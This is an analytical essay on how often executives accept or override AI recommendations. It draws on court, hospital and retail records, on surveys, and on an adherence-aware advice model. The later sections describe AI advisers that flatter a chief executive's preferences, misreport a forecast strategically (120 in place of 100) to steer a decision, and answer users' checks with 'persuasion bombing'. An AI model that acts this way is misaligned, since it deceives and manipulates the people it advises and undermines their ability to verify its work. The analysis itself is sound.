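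Most research on actual directors hasn't tested whether they follow AI advice. INSEAD and the Wharton School compared boards of human executives with a simulated board of AI agents that considered the same case (six human boards and one AI board, according to Stern's *Aye robot*). That design can compare the quality of the discussions, but it can't show whether human directors would have followed the AI's advice. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* is more relevant, but it is a registered plan with no results yet. At least 200 people with leadership experience will decide a business case, see AI advice and then decide again, so their first answers will provide a baseline.

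### How executives compare with other professionals

With so little direct evidence, the best guide is to ask which of the professions in the field records an executive most resembles. The answer depends on the condition:

| Condition | Closest comparison | Likely effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of recommendations | Judges for strategic decisions, clerks for routine approvals | Lower for strategic decisions, higher for routine ones |
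| Effort needed to disagree | Clerks | Higher |
| Blame | Judges | Higher for cautious advice, lower for bold advice |
| Speed of feedback | Judges | Little improvement with experience |
| Information the AI lacks | Store managers and merchants | Lower |
| AI drafts the options | Company directors | Higher |

Chief executives in Dataiku's survey said AI influences up to 40 business decisions a year on average, or less than one a week. The typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study got more than 5,000 reminders and warnings a year. Executives should therefore have time to think about each strategic recommendation, so neither alert fatigue nor hurried approval seems likely to be the main problem.

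That would change if AI agents began to send executives large numbers of routine requests. A heavy load pushes people towards whichever response finishes the job. A doctor gets back to work by closing the alert, while a Polish counsellor finished the case by keeping the computer's profile. An executive would clear the queue by approving the requests, so the better comparisons are the counsellors, the programmers who approve 97% of a coding agent's requests, and the Zalando managers who sign off thousands of price changes at once.

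An executive can reject a proposal with one word and rarely has to type a justification for a ministry, but somebody then has to find another solution to the problem. If the AI has produced a 30-page plan with a budget and a timetable, the executive can approve it in a minute, while a team may need several weeks to replace it. Directors in the Israeli companies sometimes asked to see alternatives, but usually wanted management to mark the one it preferred. One board refused for months to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions, and told the parties to agree on one set and bring it back for approval.

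AI also makes it easier to ask for a different plan, which 17% of the executives surveyed by the Capgemini Research Institute do when the AI contradicts them. Suppose an executive sends back the first two versions of a plan and approves the third. The acceptance rate is one in three if we count versions, but 100% if we count plans. Executives may therefore reject many drafts and still eventually approve a version of nearly every plan.

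The effect of blame is harder to predict. Newspapers report disastrous acquisitions, but hardly anyone hears about a good one that a company turned down. Executives therefore have much the same reason for caution as judges, which should make them more willing to accept advice to wait than advice to take a large risk. A written warning from the AI could be especially hard to ignore, because an executive who dismissed it would look terrible if it proved correct.

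A recommendation might also protect an executive who follows it, as Albright argues it did for Kentucky's judges, but executives seem unsure that it would. In Dataiku's survey, 94% of chief executives said they would be comfortable telling their board that AI had influenced a strategic recommendation. But in Capgemini Research Institute's survey, 72% of the executives who prefer not to discuss their use of AI publicly feared for their reputation if an AI-influenced decision went wrong. Kentucky's recommendation had a legislature's authority behind it. An AI system has no similar backing, and following software is a poor excuse for a bad decision when an executive's pay depends on good judgement. Executives may also want to disagree with AI occasionally to show that they are worth their pay, like the workers in Weitzner's model. In Capgemini's survey, 24% of executives listed pressure to prove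 that their decisions are better than AI's as a concern.

Executives get feedback slowly. Zara's managers saw sales figures within days, but executives may need five years to find out whether their company entered the right market, and they never learn how the alternative would have turned out. Unlike radiologists, who can check a flagged clot against the image, they have little chance to learn which recommendations to trust. In the same Capgemini Research Institute survey, about half were concerned that they could not verify AI output. Executives' acceptance of AI recommendations may still change over the years, but it will probably depend more on company policy, colleagues' habits and news about AI than on how good the recommendations have been.

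On strategic matters, executives often have information that the AI doesn't have. A chief executive may have heard privately that a rival is for sale, or know that the only person who could run a new division is about to resign. This knowledge should lead to more overrides, as the car-parts merchants' inside knowledge of demand did, and some of those overrides will be good. But people can also use extra information badly, as the bail judges and recruiters did.

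This advantage may shrink, because AI systems can read far more of a company's records than an executive can. SKAI has access to its board's decisions since 2008, and Ada has access to decades of General Atlantic's memos. An executive can also tell the AI about the dinner. The AI then revises its recommendation, the executive approves it, and the record contains no override even though the executive's knowledge determined the decision.

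The court and hospital records have no equivalent to an AI that writes the options as well as recommending one. A judge who disagrees with a risk tool already knows the alternatives, because the law sets them out. An executive may see only the three strategies in the AI's report. Suppose that in 100 decisions the executive picks the recommended strategy 70 times, another of the AI's strategies 25 times, and something else 5 times. The acceptance rate is 70%, but in 95 cases the company adopted a strategy the AI wrote. Marking one option as recommended may make executives more likely to choose it, though what the AI leaves out of the report probably matters more. The closest precedent is the boardroom, where management brought a single proposal and the board nearly always approved it.

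The effort it takes to disagree and the AI's control over the options probably matter most, because both apply whenever an AI prepares a complete proposal. Executives will therefore most likely approve the great majority of these proposals and express most of their disagreement by asking for changes before they decide.

Executives may treat the same AI quite differently when it criticises a decision they have already made. Like a drug alert, its advice then comes after the decision, and accepting it means admitting a mistake. Executives told Capgemini Research Institute that they expect to use AI more to challenge their thinking over the next few years. If they do, override rates could rise even as their trust in AI grows. Those rates probably won't reach nine in ten unless the criticisms are irrelevant as often as drug alerts are.

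### When the AI adapts to what executives approve

Most of the tools in the field records gave the same advice whether or not anyone followed it. An AI adviser can adjust to the person it advises, which makes its acceptance rate much harder to interpret.

There are good reasons to adjust. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model a person who follows a recommendation with some probability, the adherence level θ, and otherwise does what they have always done:

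what the person does = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

θ ranges from 0, where the person never follows the advice, to 1, where they always do. In the model, when a plan has several steps, a good recommendation is not worth giving at some values in between, because following it some of the time can be no better than never following it.

Take a company that can stay in its home market and earn €100 million. The AI has found a better plan, which is to expand abroad and sell through a local distributor, for €110 million. The executive's habit is to stay at home and to use the company's own sales team wherever it operates. Abroad, the sales team would fail and the company would lose €100 million. An executive who accepts the first step and then falls back on habit at the second is much worse off than one who ignored the AI completely. If the executive follows each step with probability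 θ, the average result is:

(1 − θ) × 100 + θ × [θ × 110 − (1 − θ) × 100]

| Chance of following each step | Average result of recommending expansion (€ million) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 50% | 52.5 |
| 90% | 90.1 |
| 100% | 110 |

The plan is worth recommending only to an executive who follows more than about 95% of recommendations. One who follows 90% would do better without it. For anyone below the threshold, the best advice is to stay at home, even though that is not the best decision. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use the term "adherence-aware" for advice that takes into account how often people follow it. They prove that when advice ignores adherence, there is no limit to how much worse than usual practice the result can be. They also give an example where partial adherence does better than either the person or the algorithm alone, because each corrects the other's mistakes.

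While the AI recommends expansion, the executive follows 90% of its advice. Once the AI adapts and recommends staying at home, which the executive would have done anyway, acceptance rises to 100% but the AI's influence falls to zero. Someone who saw only the acceptance rate would think the executive had come to trust the AI more.

A tool can still be useful when it adapts to the overrides it expects. Alibaba changed its software's recommended box sizes for orders where workers were likely to overrule them. Non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%, according to a study that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite. The workers had been right about some of those boxes, and the new recommendations reflected this.

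The model also assumes that the software is designed to get the best result and treats adherence as a constraint. Software designed to win approval could instead learn that a particular chief executive likes acquisitions and recommend more of them, and its acceptance rate would be high. A company that judges AI products by how often its executives accept their recommendations may end up buying software like this.

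An AI that adapts its advice can also make acceptance look too low. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) studies a company's AI that may adjust its recommendations to counteract advice an employee gets from another AI. Suppose the company's AI forecasts sales of 100 and predicts that the manager will average its figure with a personal chatbot's forecast of 80. It could report 120 to bring the average to 100. The log would record a departure of 20 from the recommendation, even though the manager's decision matched the company AI's actual forecast. The experiment tests a simple version of this policy with participants acting as city managers.

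In a conversation, the adjustment can happen within minutes. Capgemini Research Institute mentions a Harvard study of "persuasion bombing", in which a user tries to check an AI's answer and the AI responds with more persuasion. If an executive and an AI argue for ten minutes and then agree, the final decision doesn't show which of them changed position.

### Why executives may be different

The comparison with judges is weakest on goals. Kentucky's legislature wanted more people released than its judges did, so the judges were bound to resist the recommendations. A chief executive who dislikes an AI's goal can change it. Disagreement over goals, a major cause of overrides, should therefore be less common at the top of a company, and chief executives should accept recommendations more often than judges do. This applies less to the head of a division, who may use an AI that headquarters has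 told to cut costs. Even a chief executive may ask for long-term growth and then reject a plan that would hurt this year's bonus.

Strategic decisions are also few, large and unlike one another. The field records are useful for measuring override rates because a judge sees hundreds of similar defendants. An executive who receives 40 recommendations a year and overrides 10% of them over the long run could easily override 1 in one year and 8 in the next by chance alone. An individual executive's override rate would therefore mean very little, even with perfect logs.

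How the size of a decision affects acceptance is less clear. New York judges followed release recommendations least often when the charges were most serious, and users of coding agents rejected whole plans more often than single commands. Both findings suggest that executives will override more recommendations when more is at stake. But the Israeli boards rejected the chief executive's proposals less often on business matters than on staff and benefits. As decisions get larger, the people who prepare them may scrutinize them more while the people who give final approval scrutinize them less.

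The most serious objection to predicting executives' behavior from these records is that current AI is far more capable than nearly all of the tools they cover. Unlike a points system, a current AI system can read the company's accounts, write a case for its recommendation and answer the executive's objections. If poor explanations are the main reason people override AI, as SAS's respondents say, better explanations should raise acceptance. The experiment with the two funds suggests that better explanations would raise acceptance of bad recommendations as well as good ones. High override rates for drug alerts are an especially poor guide to how often executives will override AI, because clinicians were right to override most of those alerts.

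If an AI's recommendations are nearly always better than the executive's own ideas, accepting nearly all of them is sensible, and a low override rate is not alarming in itself. But the AI's rare mistakes will come with equally good explanations. As with the two reviewers who each rejected 5% of recommendations, one could not tell from the override rate whether an executive was catching these mistakes.

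People don't always accept advice from more capable AI. Clinicians in Kenya usually changed nothing after getting a language model's advice, while health workers in Nigeria, who had to reconsider every care plan, often changed their prescriptions. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a company's rules about when executives must stop and respond to AI could matter as much as how capable the AI is.
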